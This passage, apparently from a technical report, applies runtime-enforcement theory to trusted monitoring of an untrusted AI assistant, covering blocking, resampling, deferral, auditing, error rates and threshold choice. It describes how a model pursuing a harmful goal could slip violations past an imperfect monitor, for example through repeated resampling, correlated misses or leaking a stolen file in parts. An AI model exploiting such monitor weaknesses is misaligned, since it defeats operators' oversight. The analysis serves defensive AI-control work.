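The assistant's operators could replace the personal-data rule with a ban on all email to unapproved recipients. A program can enforce this ban by checking only the addresses. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 emails in the example are addressed to unapproved recipients. The stricter rule stops all ten violations but also blocks 5,990 emails that comply with the personal-data rule. The trusted monitor in the example flags only about 100 compliant emails but misses two of the ten violations on average.

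### Tests of rule checks on AI agents

Fixed rules can also help an agent do its job. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested such rules on an AI agent that handles airline bookings in a simulated customer-service benchmark. The airline's policy forbids some cancellations and changes, but the booking software carries out any correctly formatted request. When the agent used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, 78% of its failures left the database in the wrong state without any error message.

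Reddy and colleagues added four gates to an agent. Each gate is a short program that reads the proposed request and the current database, then either allows the request or rejects it with a reason. The agent attempted 50 tasks five times each. With the gates, its success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same, 12.3 percentage points, in a repeat with three times as many attempts. Blocking a forbidden change left the agent a chance to find a permitted solution. The reasons may account for part of the gain, since the study didn't test rejections without them.

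They then compared each rejected request with the benchmark's reference solution. A rejection was correct if the reference solution also avoided that change.

| Gate | What it is meant to block | Rejections | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancellations that the fare, timing or insurance rules forbid | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Passenger count | Any change to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |
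| Read before write | Changes to a record that the agent hasn't read | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage | Baggage changes that break the airline's rules | 42 | 2 (5%) |

All four gates are deterministic, so each returns the same result for the same input. But 40 of the baggage gate's 42 rejections were wrong. A gate enforces the rule its programmer wrote, which can differ from the policy the airline intended. The set of gates also wasn't sound in the strict sense, because if a gate crashed, the software let the request through.

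The cancellation gate accounted for nearly all of the improvement. In one task, the user gives the agent false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled this task correctly in 16 out of 16 attempts with the gates, and in at most one out of 16 without them. The gate took the facts from the database, so the user's false information didn't affect it.

Adding gates produced no measurable improvement in a retail version of the benchmark, where the shop's software already refused most forbidden requests. Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that a program can check from the request and the current state of the database, which excludes policies that need legal interpretation or human judgement. They also tested the gates on the same tasks they used to write them, so the gains might be smaller on new tasks.

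Studies of other systems have reported higher figures. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that AgentSpec, a language for writing runtime rules, prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and took milliseconds to check each rule. Agent-C, which constrains a model as it writes each request, raised GPT-5's compliance with rules about the order of actions from 83.7% to 100% and slightly increased the share of tasks the model completed. The survey gives its lowest certainty rating to the claim that runtime rules achieve full compliance, because the evidence comes from two studies in narrow settings.

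Preventing individual violations may still leave the task undone. In another study the survey covers, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by customer-service agents, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. This finding also has the lowest certainty rating, because nobody has replicated it.

Someone also has to write the rules in a form that a program can check. Operators might ask a language model to translate them from English, but the translation can be wrong. In a benchmark described in the survey, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language, and 96.1% of its translations were correctly formatted but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. The rates may differ for safety rules, but a monitor can enforce a mistranslated rule perfectly and give its operators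 false confidence.

Simple rules are easier to check for mistakes. Ray considers whether a program can determine if a set of rules would ever forbid anything, which would catch a rule that has no effect. No algorithm can do this in general if the rules use two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. An algorithm exists for a restricted class, in which counters only increase and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers. The transfer cap and the revocation rule are both in this class.

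### A judge for the missing fact

Instead of adopting a stricter rule, a monitor can keep the original policy and estimate whatever a program can't check. Trusted monitoring uses a trusted model as the judge and takes its score as the estimate, so any guarantee depends on the judge's error rates.

Operators have to decide whether "suspicious" means likely to cause harm or likely to be deliberate, because the same monitor can look good by one standard and poor by the other. Suppose a model submits 10 programs with deliberate faults and 200 with honest mistakes that would do similar damage. The monitor flags eight of the deliberate faults and 50 of the mistakes. If the policy forbids harmful intent, the monitor has caught 80% of violations and raised 50 false alarms. If the policy forbids harmful effects, the monitor has caught 58 of 210 violations, or about 28%. A catch rate therefore means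 little unless the people who measured it say what they counted as a violation.

Of the assistant's three rules, only the personal-data rule needs an AI judge, and only for emails to unapproved recipients. If a program first passed the 4,000 emails addressed to approved recipients, the model would score only the other 6,000, which include all ten violations. With the same error rates, the model would still catch eight of the ten on average, but it would flag about 60 compliant emails instead of 100.

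## What do blocking, resampling, deferral and auditing correspond to in enforcement theory?

When the monitor flags an email, the operators can shut the assistant down, block the email, ask the assistant for a different one, defer to a reviewer, or let the email be sent and audit it afterwards. Each response has a counterpart in enforcement theory, and the responses available to a monitor help determine which policies it can enforce.

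### Four kinds of automaton

Schneider's monitor can only terminate its target. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002), gave monitors more options. They describe a monitor as a machine that receives the sequence of actions the target proposes and outputs the sequence that takes effect. What it can do with each proposed action depends on the kind of automaton:

- A *truncation automaton* can accept the action or halt the target.
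- A *suppression automaton* can also drop the action and let the target continue.
- An *insertion automaton* can accept the action or halt the target, and it can also add actions of its own first.
- An *edit automaton* can do all of these things.

One of their examples is a program that acquires a resource, uses it at most twice and then releases it. The operators have promised two uses but find that their system can handle only one. A truncation automaton would have to terminate the program at the second use, so the program would never release the resource. A suppression automaton can drop the second use and accept the release. If a program keeps a resource for too long, an insertion automaton can add the missing release.

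Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that an edit automaton needs only two operations. It can add an action to the output while the proposed action waits, or drop the proposed action. To accept an action, it adds a copy to the output and drops the original. To halt the target, it drops every action from then on.

Their definition of enforcement requires soundness and transparency, but lets the monitor turn a compliant trace into an equivalent one. In the strictest version, the two traces must be identical. Neither requirement sets a time limit, so the monitor may delay actions as long as it eventually releases every action in a compliant trace.

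In their earlier paper, Bauer and colleagues used a stricter standard, under which the monitor had to accept each action of a compliant trace before receiving the next. They proved that if the target can produce any sequence of actions and stop at any point, even an edit automaton, which can add and drop actions, can enforce only safety properties under this standard. To enforce more, the monitor must also be able to wait, or the target must be known in advance never to produce certain traces.

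### Holding back a payment

Suppose a policy requires a confirmation at some point after every payment, and one confirmation covers all earlier payments. Ray uses a policy of this kind to compare edit automata with gates. Like the earlier rule requiring a receipt after every transfer, the policy isn't a safety property, because a later confirmation can make the trace comply.

An edit automaton can enforce the policy by holding each payment, and everything the target proposes after it, until the confirmation arrives.

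| Step | Target proposes | Monitor holds | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write note | Nothing | Write note |
| 2 | Pay | Pay | Nothing |
| 3 | Write note | Pay, write note | Nothing |
| 4 | Confirm | Nothing | Pay, write note, confirm |

If the target stops after step 3, only the first note has taken effect, and that trace complies. If the target confirms, all four actions take effect in their original order. The monitor must also hold the harmless second note, because releasing it before the payment would change the order of a compliant trace.

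Bauer and colleagues describe a looser version, in which customers at a market take apples and pay for them. The automaton holds back whichever action comes first, the taking or the payment, and releases both together. If a customer pays and then browses before taking the apples, the browsing takes effect immediately, so the payment happens later than the customer proposed. If a customer takes apples and doesn't pay for them immediately, the automaton issues a warning and aborts the deal. The automaton's enforcement is *conservative*, meaning that it is sound but may change traces that already comply.

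Holding actions back works for a large class of policies that Ligatti and colleagues call *infinite renewal properties*. Under such a policy, an infinite trace complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings comply. Each time the trace so far complies, the monitor releases the actions it is holding. If an infinite trace complies, a longer complying beginning always follows, so the monitor eventually releases every action. If the trace violates the policy, only finitely many of its beginnings comply, and the monitor releases nothing after the last of them. The method also requires that the empty trace comply and that an algorithm can decide whether any finite trace complies.

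Every safety property is an infinite renewal property, and so are some liveness properties. But a small change to the payment policy puts it outside the class. Suppose each payment needs its own numbered confirmation, and the target proposes pay₁, pay₂, confirm₁, pay₃, confirm₂, pay₄, confirm₃ and so on forever. Every payment is eventually confirmed, so the trace complies, but at every point after the first action at least one payment is unconfirmed. A monitor that waits until every payment so far is confirmed would hold the whole trace forever. Ligatti and colleagues give the same pattern for a program that opens and closes resources, and show that an edit automaton can't enforce the rule that the program must eventually close every resource it opens.

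### When the monitor can't wait

Ray's gate can't defer an action, and Ray proves that no such gate can enforce the payment policy. One target might pay and then confirm, while another pays and then does nothing more. The gate has the same information in both cases when the payment comes. It must allow the first target's payment, because paying and then confirming complies with the policy. It therefore also allows the second target's payment, and it can't take the money back.

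Replacing the payment doesn't help, because a different action would alter the compliant trace and an equivalent payment would leave the other target in violation.

Irreversibility is only part of the obstacle, since a payment that the monitor hasn't released doesn't need to be reversed. Holding an action fails when something later depends on its result. If the confirmation is a receipt from the bank, it will never arrive while the monitor holds the payment. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same problem with email, where a monitor can't pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, check how the target uses the reply and then decide not to have sent the message. Delay also changes the effect of some actions, such as an order to buy shares at the current price.

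Operators can still hold actions back when the target can work on a copy. Ligatti and colleagues compare their method to a database transaction, which applies a set of changes only once the set is complete. A company could have an untrusted model edit a copy of its code and merge the changes only after a passing test run. It could then enforce the policy that a passing test run follows every change, even though this isn't a safety property. The copy must behave enough like the original for the model to do its work.

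### Degrees of control

Basin and colleagues divide actions into those that are controllable and those that are only observable, which suits a monitor that terminates its target. For monitors that also add actions, *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* sorts actions into four classes.

| Class | Can the monitor block it? | Can the monitor add it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | Opening a file |
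| Suppressible | Yes | No | Sending an email |
| Insertable | No | Yes | A delay before a request |
| Observable | No | No | A tick of the clock |

The classes form a lattice, with controllable actions at the top and observable ones at the bottom. Suppressible and insertable actions lie between them, and neither ranks above the other. Schneider's model treats every action as suppressible, and the edit automata of Ligatti and colleagues treat every action as controllable. Moving an action up the lattice never reduces the set of policies a monitor can enforce and may enlarge it.

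To defer a payment, the monitor must be able to withhold it and insert it into the trace later, so the payment must be controllable. Every action the target proposes between the payment and the confirmation must also be controllable. If one is only suppressible, the monitor can stop it but can't restore it when the confirmation arrives.

An action's class depends on how the operators built the system. The assistant's emails are controllable if the software stores each one and can send it later. They are suppressible but not controllable if sending requires a secret key that the assistant has and the monitor lacks. They are observable but not suppressible if the software detects each one only after the assistant has sent it.

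### Matching the responses to the theory

| Response | Counterpart in the theory | What breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Truncation | One false alarm ends the run, including all the compliant actions still to come |
| Blocking | Suppression | A false alarm removes a compliant action, and the target may be unable to continue without it |
| Resampling | Replacement by an action from the same untrusted source | The new action may also violate the policy, and each try is another chance for the monitor to miss a violation |
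| Deferral | A query to an oracle, or insertion of a trusted action | The reviewer may be wrong or too late, and never receives the violations that the monitor missed |
| Auditing after the event | Observation without control | The violation has already happened |

With a perfect monitor, shutdown and blocking would both be sound for any safety property whose violations the monitor can prevent. They differ more when the monitor makes mistakes. Suppose a target takes 100 compliant actions and the illustrative monitor flags each independently with probability 1%. The probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so shutting the target down at the first flag would cut short most such runs. Blocking only the flagged actions would lose one action per run on average.

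Blocking also has drawbacks. Bauer and colleagues point out that a program may not work properly after a monitor suppresses one of its actions, for instance if the action was meant to obtain input. They suggest that the monitor signal the program so that it can recover. An AI agent can often use a rejection message to choose a different action, as the airline booking agent could. But the message also gives the agent information about what the monitor flags, and the agent may change its behaviour in response.

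### Resampling

Basin and colleagues mention a version of their model in which the system requests the monitor's permission before each controllable action. If the monitor refuses, the system continues with an alternative, which may also need permission. Resampling follows the same pattern. Repeated requests do no harm if the check is exact. For example, the monitor would block a transfer above the assistant's daily cap every time the assistant proposed it.

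Ray allows a gate to replace an action only if the replacement keeps the trace within the policy. Resampling takes another proposal from the untrusted model, which may itself violate the policy. The monitor therefore has to score the new proposal too, and may miss a violation.

Suppose 10% of the model's proposals violate the policy and each proposal is independent of the others. The illustrative monitor misses 20% of violations and flags 1% of compliant actions. Out of 1,000 first proposals, on average:

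- 100 violate the policy, of which 20 pass
- 900 comply, of which 891 pass

About 2.2% of the 911 proposals that pass are violations. If the operators replace each flagged proposal with a fresh one until something passes, the share remains 2.2%, because every fresh proposal has the same chances of being a violation and of being flagged. Resampling is worthwhile here because blocking would leave 89 of the 1,000 tasks without an action, while resampling gives those tasks about 87 compliant actions and two violations.

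The calculation changes if every proposal violates the policy, as it might if the model were pursuing a single harmful goal. One proposal passes with probability 20%. If the operators allow three independent tries, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488,

or about 49%. With ten tries it is 89%. The operators would in effect be searching for a violation that their monitor can't detect.

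They can avoid this by counting earlier flags against the whole set of proposals. The next table compares four rules, again for independent proposals. Under each rule, the action that goes ahead is one the monitor did not flag.

| Rule | Chance that an action goes ahead if every proposal violates | Chance that an action goes ahead if 10% of proposals violate |
|---|---|---|
| Take one proposal and block it if the monitor flags it | 20% | 91% |
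| Take up to three proposals and use the first that passes | 49% | 99.9% |
| Take three proposals and use one if the monitor flags at most one | 10% | 98% |
| Take three proposals and use one only if the monitor flags none | 0.8% | 76% |

Allowing at most one flag in three does better than simple blocking in both columns, but the operators have to generate and score three proposals every time. The advantage depends on the monitor's verdicts on the three proposals being independent. They may not be, because proposals from one model for one task are often alike, and a monitor that misses a violation once may miss it again. If every proposal were a violation and the monitor gave all three the same verdict, all four rules would let a violation through 20% of the time.

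Earlier flags should also make the operators trust a proposal less when it passes. Suppose they believe there is a 1% chance that every proposal for a task violates the policy, and a 99% chance that only 10% do. If the first proposal passes, it has a 2.4% chance of being a violation. If the first two proposals are flagged instead, the chance that every proposal violates the policy rises from 1% to about 45%. A third proposal that passes then has a 17% chance of being a violation, even if its score is as low as that of a first proposal that passes.

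Ray shows the value of this memory in a small model where blocking one proposal produces another. The second proposal always gets the same score, but it violates the policy with probability 60% if the first scored high and 2% if the first scored low. When the risk of a violation is limited to 5% per episode, the best rule that remembers the first score blocks an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per episode. The best rule that uses only the current score and the number of tries so far blocks 0.86. These figures were calculated for an invented setting, so they show that forgetting earlier scores can lead a monitor to block more compliant proposals, but they don't estimate how many more it would block with real agents.

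### Deferral

A reviewer can respond to a flagged action either by giving a verdict on it, which corresponds to answering an oracle query, or by supplying a different action, which corresponds to inserting one from a trusted source. Ray treats escalation to a reviewer as a form of replacement, assuming that the reviewer always returns an action that keeps the trace within the policy. He makes no claim about human reviewers who can be wrong.

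Let u be the sequence of actions that have taken effect, and suppose u is a good prefix of a safety property, meaning that some continuation of it complies. The reviewer lets through an action b, either the original proposal or a replacement. Deferral preserves soundness if ub is still a good prefix when b takes effect, so the reviewer must be right about b and must answer before the action takes effect.

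The software has to hold the action while the reviewer decides. If the reviewer never answers, continuing to hold the action ensures that the trace still satisfies a safety property, but it may delay a compliant action forever. If the software instead releases the action after a time limit, the trace is no longer guaranteed to satisfy the property.

A reviewer's approval may be right when it is given but wrong by the time the action takes effect. Suppose a reviewer approves one of the assistant's emails, and the user revokes the assistant's access before the software sends it. Sending the email would then violate the revocation rule. Similarly, suppose the assistant has already sent a recipient $500 under its $1,000 daily cap, and two reviewers separately approve further transfers of $400 and $300. Either transfer alone would stay within the cap, but together they bring the total to $1,200.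 The monitor should therefore check its exact rules again just before it releases each action.

Even a perfect and immediate reviewer can't correct the monitor's misses, because those actions never reach review. In the example with 10,000 emails, the reviewer blocks the eight violations that the monitor flags and releases the compliant emails flagged by mistake, so false alarms cause only delay. The two missed violations still go out, so the scheme misses 20% of violations and isn't sound. If the reviewer wrongly approved one in ten of the flagged violations, the overall miss rate would rise to 28%.

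A trusted model can also make mistakes when it writes the replacement, even though operators trust it not to work against them. For example, it might include a customer's address in an email that it rewrites. The replacement must also be an action that the model can take. Bauer and colleagues give the example of two parties who must exchange signed documents. If one party signs and the other refuses, a monitor can't complete the exchange, because it doesn't have the second party's private key.

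### Auditing after the event

When operators audit an action that has already taken effect, they can observe any violation but can't prevent it. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* proves that if a monitor can observe actions but can't control any of them, the only policy it can enforce is one that nothing can violate. Auditing emails after they are sent therefore can't enforce a rule against sending personal data, even if the auditor reads every email and never makes a mistake.

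An audit can still help enforce rules about later actions. For example, the operators could require that the assistant send nothing more after an auditor reports a violation. A monitor can enforce this like the revocation rule, with the auditor's report in place of the user's revocation. The rule limits the damage to violations that occur before the report, so a slow audit leaves more time for harm.

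Some violations are also repairable. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* analyses a monitor that can't delay or block anything but can add actions afterwards, such as closing a file that a program left open. Such a monitor can enforce a policy if it can repair any finite trace with a finite number of further steps, and can keep doing so for as long as the target runs. Operators who can undo code changes could use audits to enforce the policy that every harmful change is eventually reversed. To guarantee this, they would have to find every harmful change. A limited audit budget covers only some of them, and its value depends on how the operators choose which actions to examine. For the assistant's personal-data rule, even a complete audit would come too late, because no later action can make a recipient forget what an email contained.

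## What can a monitor that sometimes errs guarantee?

The illustrative monitor misses 20% of violations, so it isn't sound, and it flags 1% of compliant emails, so it isn't transparent. It might still support a weaker guarantee, such as a limit on how often a violation gets through. The value of such a guarantee depends on where the errors come from. Errors caused by the monitor's own random choices are the easiest to analyse.

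### Monitors that toss coins

Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan, in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of Randomization in Finite State Monitors*, studied monitors that choose their next state at random. A *finite-state probabilistic monitor* has four parts:

- a finite set Q of states
- an initial state
- a reject state, which the monitor never leaves once it has entered it
- a function δ, where δ(q, a, q′) is the probability of moving from state q to state q′ on reading action a

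The monitor raises an alarm when it enters the reject state. The probability that it has done so never decreases as the trace grows, and its limit is r(σ), the probability that the monitor rejects the whole trace σ. If every value of δ is 0 or 1, the monitor is deterministic and r(σ) is also 0 or 1.

A monitor with *one-sided errors* either misses some violations or raises some false alarms, but never both, while one with *two-sided errors* may do both. Chadha and colleagues define these cases by the value of r(σ), which they compare with a cut-off x strictly between 0 and 1 for two-sided errors.

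| Possible errors | Compliant traces | Violating traces |
|---|---|---|
| Misses only | r(σ) = 0 | r(σ) > 0 |
| False alarms only | r(σ) < 1 | r(σ) = 1 |
| Both, with a non-strict cut-off | r(σ) ≤ x | r(σ) > x |
| Both, with a strict cut-off | r(σ) < x | r(σ) ≥ x |

A monitor whose only errors are false alarms can detect violations of some policies that aren't safety properties. Suppose the assistant may make any finite number of failed login attempts but must not fail forever. Any finite trace can be continued in a way that complies, so this isn't a safety property. The monitor tosses a fair coin after each failed attempt and raises an alarm on heads. If the failures never stop, it raises an alarm with probability one. If they stop after n attempts, it has raised a false alarm with probability 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which is below one, as the definition requires. But after ten attempts this probability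 is 99.9%, so an alarm is very weak evidence that the failures will never stop.

Chadha and colleagues also describe a monitor with two-sided errors. It reads a trace of zeros and ones as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and rejects the trace with a probability equal to that number. If x is irrational, this monitor needs only three states to separate the numbers up to x from those above it. No finite machine can do this without randomness, because the digits of x never settle into a repeating pattern. However, the monitor rejects numbers just below and just above x with almost the same probability, so nobody could tell from a realistic number of runs which side of x such a number was on.

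Chadha and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a monitor to be *robust*, meaning that there is some fixed ε > 0 such that |r(σ) − x| > ε for every trace σ. They prove that robust monitors recognise exactly the *regular* safety properties, those that a finite-state machine can check without making random choices.

One direction is immediate, because a machine without coins rejects each trace with probability 0 or 1 and is therefore robust. The other direction compares the histories that a monitor has to tell apart:

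1. After any finite trace, the monitor is in each of its states with some probability. A list of |Q| probabilities therefore describes everything it retains about the past.
2. Suppose the same continuation makes history u₁ comply and history u₂ violate the policy. Robustness requires the two rejection probabilities to differ by more than 2ε.
3. The continuation is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the two lists. Added up over all the states, their entries must differ by more than 2ε.
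4. Only finitely many lists of |Q| probabilities can all be that far apart. The monitor therefore has to distinguish only finitely many kinds of history, which a finite machine can do without coins.

Coin tosses therefore don't extend the class of enforceable policies if error probabilities must stay away from the cut-off. They also make a monitor harder to check. No algorithm can always determine whether a monitor with two-sided errors permits any trace at all, although one exists for monitors with one-sided errors.

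### Random errors and systematic errors

Operators can reduce the errors of a robust monitor by running it several times. Suppose a coin-tossing monitor rejects every violating trace with probability 80% and every compliant trace with probability 1%. The operators run five copies with independent coins and raise an alarm if at least two of them reject. The probability of a miss falls from 20% to 0.7%, and the probability of a false alarm falls from 1% to 0.1%. With more copies and a suitable alarm threshold, the operators could bring both probabilities as close to zero as they liked.

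The illustrative monitor has the same two error rates, but repetition may not improve it at all. The coin-tossing monitor has an 80% chance of catching each violating trace, and the coins are its only source of randomness. For a trusted model, the 80% is the share of violations it catches in some collection of emails. If the model always gives the same email the same score, it catches some violations every time and misses the others every time, so five copies return identical verdicts. Ray ran his judges at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a language model's output, so running them again would mostly reproduce their mistakes.

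Operators could let the model's output vary and combine several verdicts on each email. Suppose the model flags three-quarters of violations every time and each of the others one time in five. A single run then catches 80% of violations. Five runs with an alarm at two flags catch only about 82%. A hundred runs with an alarm at 40 flags catch 75%, because a violation flagged one time in five almost never collects 40 flags. Repetition gives operators a more accurate estimate of how the model tends to judge an email, but that tendency may be wrong.

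A second model helps if it misses different violations. Ray derives limits for a gate that blocks an action when any of its judges flags it. For two judges that each miss 20% of violations and flag 1% of compliant emails:

- The share of violations that both judges miss is between 0% and 20%, and would be 4% if their misses were independent.
- The share of compliant emails that at least one judge flags is between 1% and 2%.

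Two separately measured catch rates therefore don't show whether the second judge catches violations that the first misses. To find out, the operators need to run both judges on the same violations and count how many both miss.

### Promises that hold for every target

Operators might want a guarantee that holds whichever violations occur, such as "this monitor catches at least 80% of violations, whatever target it watches". Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues prove in *On Probabilistic Monitorability* that a monitor that makes no random choices can meet such a guarantee only if it catches every violation. They model the target as a system that chooses each action with fixed probabilities, and they require the guarantee to hold for every such system.

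A monitor that catches at least 80% of violations for every possible target must catch all of them. If it missed even one violating trace, a target that produced only that trace would always violate the policy and never be caught, so the monitor's catch rate for that target would be zero. The same argument holds if the guaranteed rate is 1% instead of 80%. It also applies to false alarms. If at least half of a monitor's alarms are genuine for every possible target, then all of them are.

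Aceto and colleagues conclude that a monitor can gain from probability only if it uses randomness itself or has some information about the target. A trusted model that doesn't use randomness therefore has a catch rate only for a particular source of violations. If its operators measured a catch rate of 80% on one collection of emails, the rate could be anything from 0% to 100% for an untrusted model that writes different emails.

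### Measuring inexact enforcement

Enforcement theorists have also measured the errors of monitors that make no mistakes about individual actions but can't foresee later ones. *A Quantitative Approach for Inexact Enforcement of Security Policies* (Drábik, Martinelli and Morisset, 2012) uses an example based on emergency rules in healthcare. A dangerous action needs supervision beforehand, while a critical action may go ahead without it if supervision follows within two steps. Because later supervision can repair the trace, this policy isn't a safety property, and a monitor that can only stop the target can't enforce it both soundly and transparently.

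For each monitor, Drábik and colleagues count the traces for which the monitor's output violates the policy and the compliant traces that the monitor cuts short. They calculated both counts over all 341 traces of up to four actions.

| Monitor | Rule | Output violates the policy | Compliant but cut short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt all | Stop the target at once | 0% | 45% |
| Strict | Stop before any step that needs later repair | 0% | 11% |
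| Next step | Allow a critical action, then stop unless supervision comes next | 25% | 4% |
| Last chance | Stop only when no repair is possible | 21% | 0% |
| Allow all | Never stop the target | 54% | 0% |

The next-step monitor is worse than the last-chance monitor on both measures, even though it intervenes earlier. Suppose the target proposes a critical action, then a harmless one, then supervision. This trace complies, but the next-step monitor stops the target after the critical action and so causes a violation by preventing the supervision.

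The monitors rank differently when some violations are worse than others. Drábik and colleagues weighted each violating output by the number of unsupervised actions in it, so a lower score means less damage. The next-step monitor scored 0.25 and the last-chance monitor 0.28. A compromise monitor, which allows one critical action but not a second until supervision arrives, scored 0.23 and cut short 2% of traces.

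All these figures treat the 341 traces as equally likely, which no real target would make them. Drábik and colleagues also give a version that uses the probability of each trace, which a hospital might estimate from how often a particular nurse has asked for supervision in the past. Mallios, Bauer and colleagues (2015) attach both a probability and a cost to every trace, so that operators can compare monitors by their expected cost:

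expected cost = Σ P(σ) × cost(σ), summed over all traces σ

Designers can build a monitor with the lowest expected cost by using information about how the system and its environment will probably behave. A trusted model makes a different sort of error, because it can misjudge the email it reads. Its operators can still weigh misses against false alarms in the same way and set the threshold accordingly.

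### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the trusted model gives each email one of four scores. The next table shows the share of violations and the share of compliant emails that receive each score. The *likelihood ratio* is the first share divided by the second.

| Score | Share of violations | Share of compliant emails | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 50% | 0.2% | 250 |
| High | 30% | 0.8% | 37.5 |
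| Low | 15% | 19% | 0.79 |
| Very low | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |

If the monitor flags the top two scores, it misses 20% of violations and flags 1% of compliant emails, as the illustrative monitor does. If it also flags low scores, it misses 5% of violations but flags 20% of compliant emails. To miss none, it has to flag every email. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. When the operators set the threshold, they choose one point on the curve, called the *operating point*.

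One way to choose a threshold is to compare expected costs. Suppose reviewing a false alarm costs $20 and a leak of personal data costs $5,000. With ten violations among 10,000 emails, flagging only the top two scores leads to an average of two leaks and about 100 false alarms, which cost about $12,000. Flagging low scores as well leads to an average of half a leak and about 2,000 false alarms, which cost about $42,000. But if a leak costs $50,000, the totals are about $102,000 and $65,000, so the lower threshold is cheaper.

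Operators who can't put a price on a leak might instead set the highest miss rate they will accept and minimise false alarms. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem in 1933. Their test flags emails in order of their scores' likelihood ratios, highest first, until it has caught enough violations. If flagging all the emails with the last score would catch more than necessary, the test flags a random portion of them. For a miss rate of 10% in the example, the monitor flags all emails with very high or high scores and a random two-thirds of those with low scores. Its false-alarm rate is 1% + ⅔ × 19%, or about 13.7%.

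No other rule based on the same scores can do better than the Neyman–Pearson test. Let v(s) and c(s) be the shares of violations and compliant emails that receive score s. Let φ*(s) be the probability that the test flags score s, and let k be the likelihood ratio at which it stops flagging. Let φ be any other rule that catches at least as many violations.

1. Where v(s) > k·c(s), the test always flags, so φ*(s) − φ(s) is at least zero.
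2. Where v(s) < k·c(s), the test never flags, so φ*(s) − φ(s) is at most zero.
3. In every case, therefore, (φ*(s) − φ(s)) × (v(s) − k·c(s)) ≥ 0.
4. Adding this up over all scores shows that the test's catch rate minus the other rule's is at least k times its false-alarm rate minus the other rule's.
5. The other rule catches at least as many violations, so the difference in catch rates is at most zero. The difference in false-alarm rates must be at most zero too.

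A simple threshold on the score is the best rule only if a higher score always means a higher likelihood ratio. If the model gave some of the worst violations unusually low scores, the best rule would flag both very high and very low scores. Ray points out that no ensemble or wrapper can exceed the Neyman–Pearson limit if it uses the same information. More information can improve the limit and never makes it worse. However, the limit assumes the best possible use of the information, and a particular model may judge less well when given more to read.

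### Two monitors with the same area

Researchers often summarise an ROC curve by the area under it, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant action, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a monitor that guesses at random and 1 for one that separates the two groups perfectly.

An AUC between these extremes doesn't determine how a monitor performs at any particular threshold. Consider two monitors that give only high and low scores:

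- Monitor A gives high scores to 80% of violations and to no compliant emails.
- Monitor B gives high scores to all violations and to 20% of compliant emails.

Both have an AUC of 0.9. The next table applies the best possible rule to each, with random flagging where it helps.

| Requirement | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag at most 1% of compliant emails | Catches about 80% of violations | Catches 5% of violations |
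| Miss at most 5% of violations | Flags 75% of compliant emails | Flags 19% of compliant emails |

Monitor A suits operators who have few reviewers and can tolerate some misses, and Monitor B suits those who can't accept misses and have the staff to check a fifth of all emails. Ray therefore recommends setting a target for both error rates instead of relying on the AUC alone. His example target is a miss rate of at most 5% and a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, which neither monitor meets.

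### Ten violations in one run

A miss rate describes a single action, but an untrusted model may attempt many violations in one run. Suppose it attempts ten, and the illustrative monitor misses each with probability 20%. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least one violation passes is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

The monitor flags at least one of the ten with probability 1 − 0.2¹⁰, so it would miss all ten about once in ten million runs.

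The misses may instead be fully correlated, so that the monitor catches either all ten violations or none. This could happen if the model repeats a single method that the monitor detects either every time or never.

| | Independent misses | Fully shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| At least one violation passes | 89% | 20% |
| The monitor flags at least one violation | Over 99.9999% | 80% |
| Average number of violations that pass | 2 | 2 |

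Which row matters depends on the harm. If each email could leak a customer's medical records, a single miss does serious damage, so the operators need the probability that at least one gets past the monitor. Shared misses lower that probability because they are concentrated in fewer runs.

Now suppose the assistant is sending out a stolen file in ten parts, all of which are needed to use it, and the monitor misses each part 20% of the time. Blocking any one part prevents the harm, so the probability of at least one flag is what matters. The assistant almost never succeeds if the misses are independent, but it succeeds in 20% of runs if the monitor misses either every part or none. The probability of at least one flag also matters when the operators mainly want to find out that their model is working against them, since one confirmed violation may be enough to withdraw it.

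Other harms add up, as when each violation is a theft of $100. The average loss is $200 per run in both cases, but with shared misses the loss is $1,000 in one run out of five and nothing in the others.

If the run stops at the first flagged violation, at least one violation passes only if the monitor misses the first, which has a 20% probability in both cases. With independent misses, an average of 0.25 violations pass before the run ends. With shared misses, the average is still two, because a monitor that misses the first violation misses all the others too.

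Real errors probably fall between the two cases. Suppose the model uses one method throughout each run. In 80% of runs it chooses a method that the monitor catches 95% of the time, and in the rest it chooses one that the monitor catches only 20% of the time. The overall catch rate is still 80%. If each run contains ten violations, at least one passes in about 52% of runs, and the monitor flags at least one in about 98%. An 80% catch rate is compatible with all these outcomes and with worse ones. If the monitor missed exactly two of the ten violations in every run, at least one would always pass.

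Ray gives the general formula for independent misses. If the monitor misses each violation with probability β and all H actions in a run are violations, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − β)ᴴ. If each action is a violation with probability q, it is 1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ. With β = 0.2 and 10,000 emails, of which one in a thousand is a violation on average, the probability is about 86%, nearly as high as the 89% for ten violations in a row.

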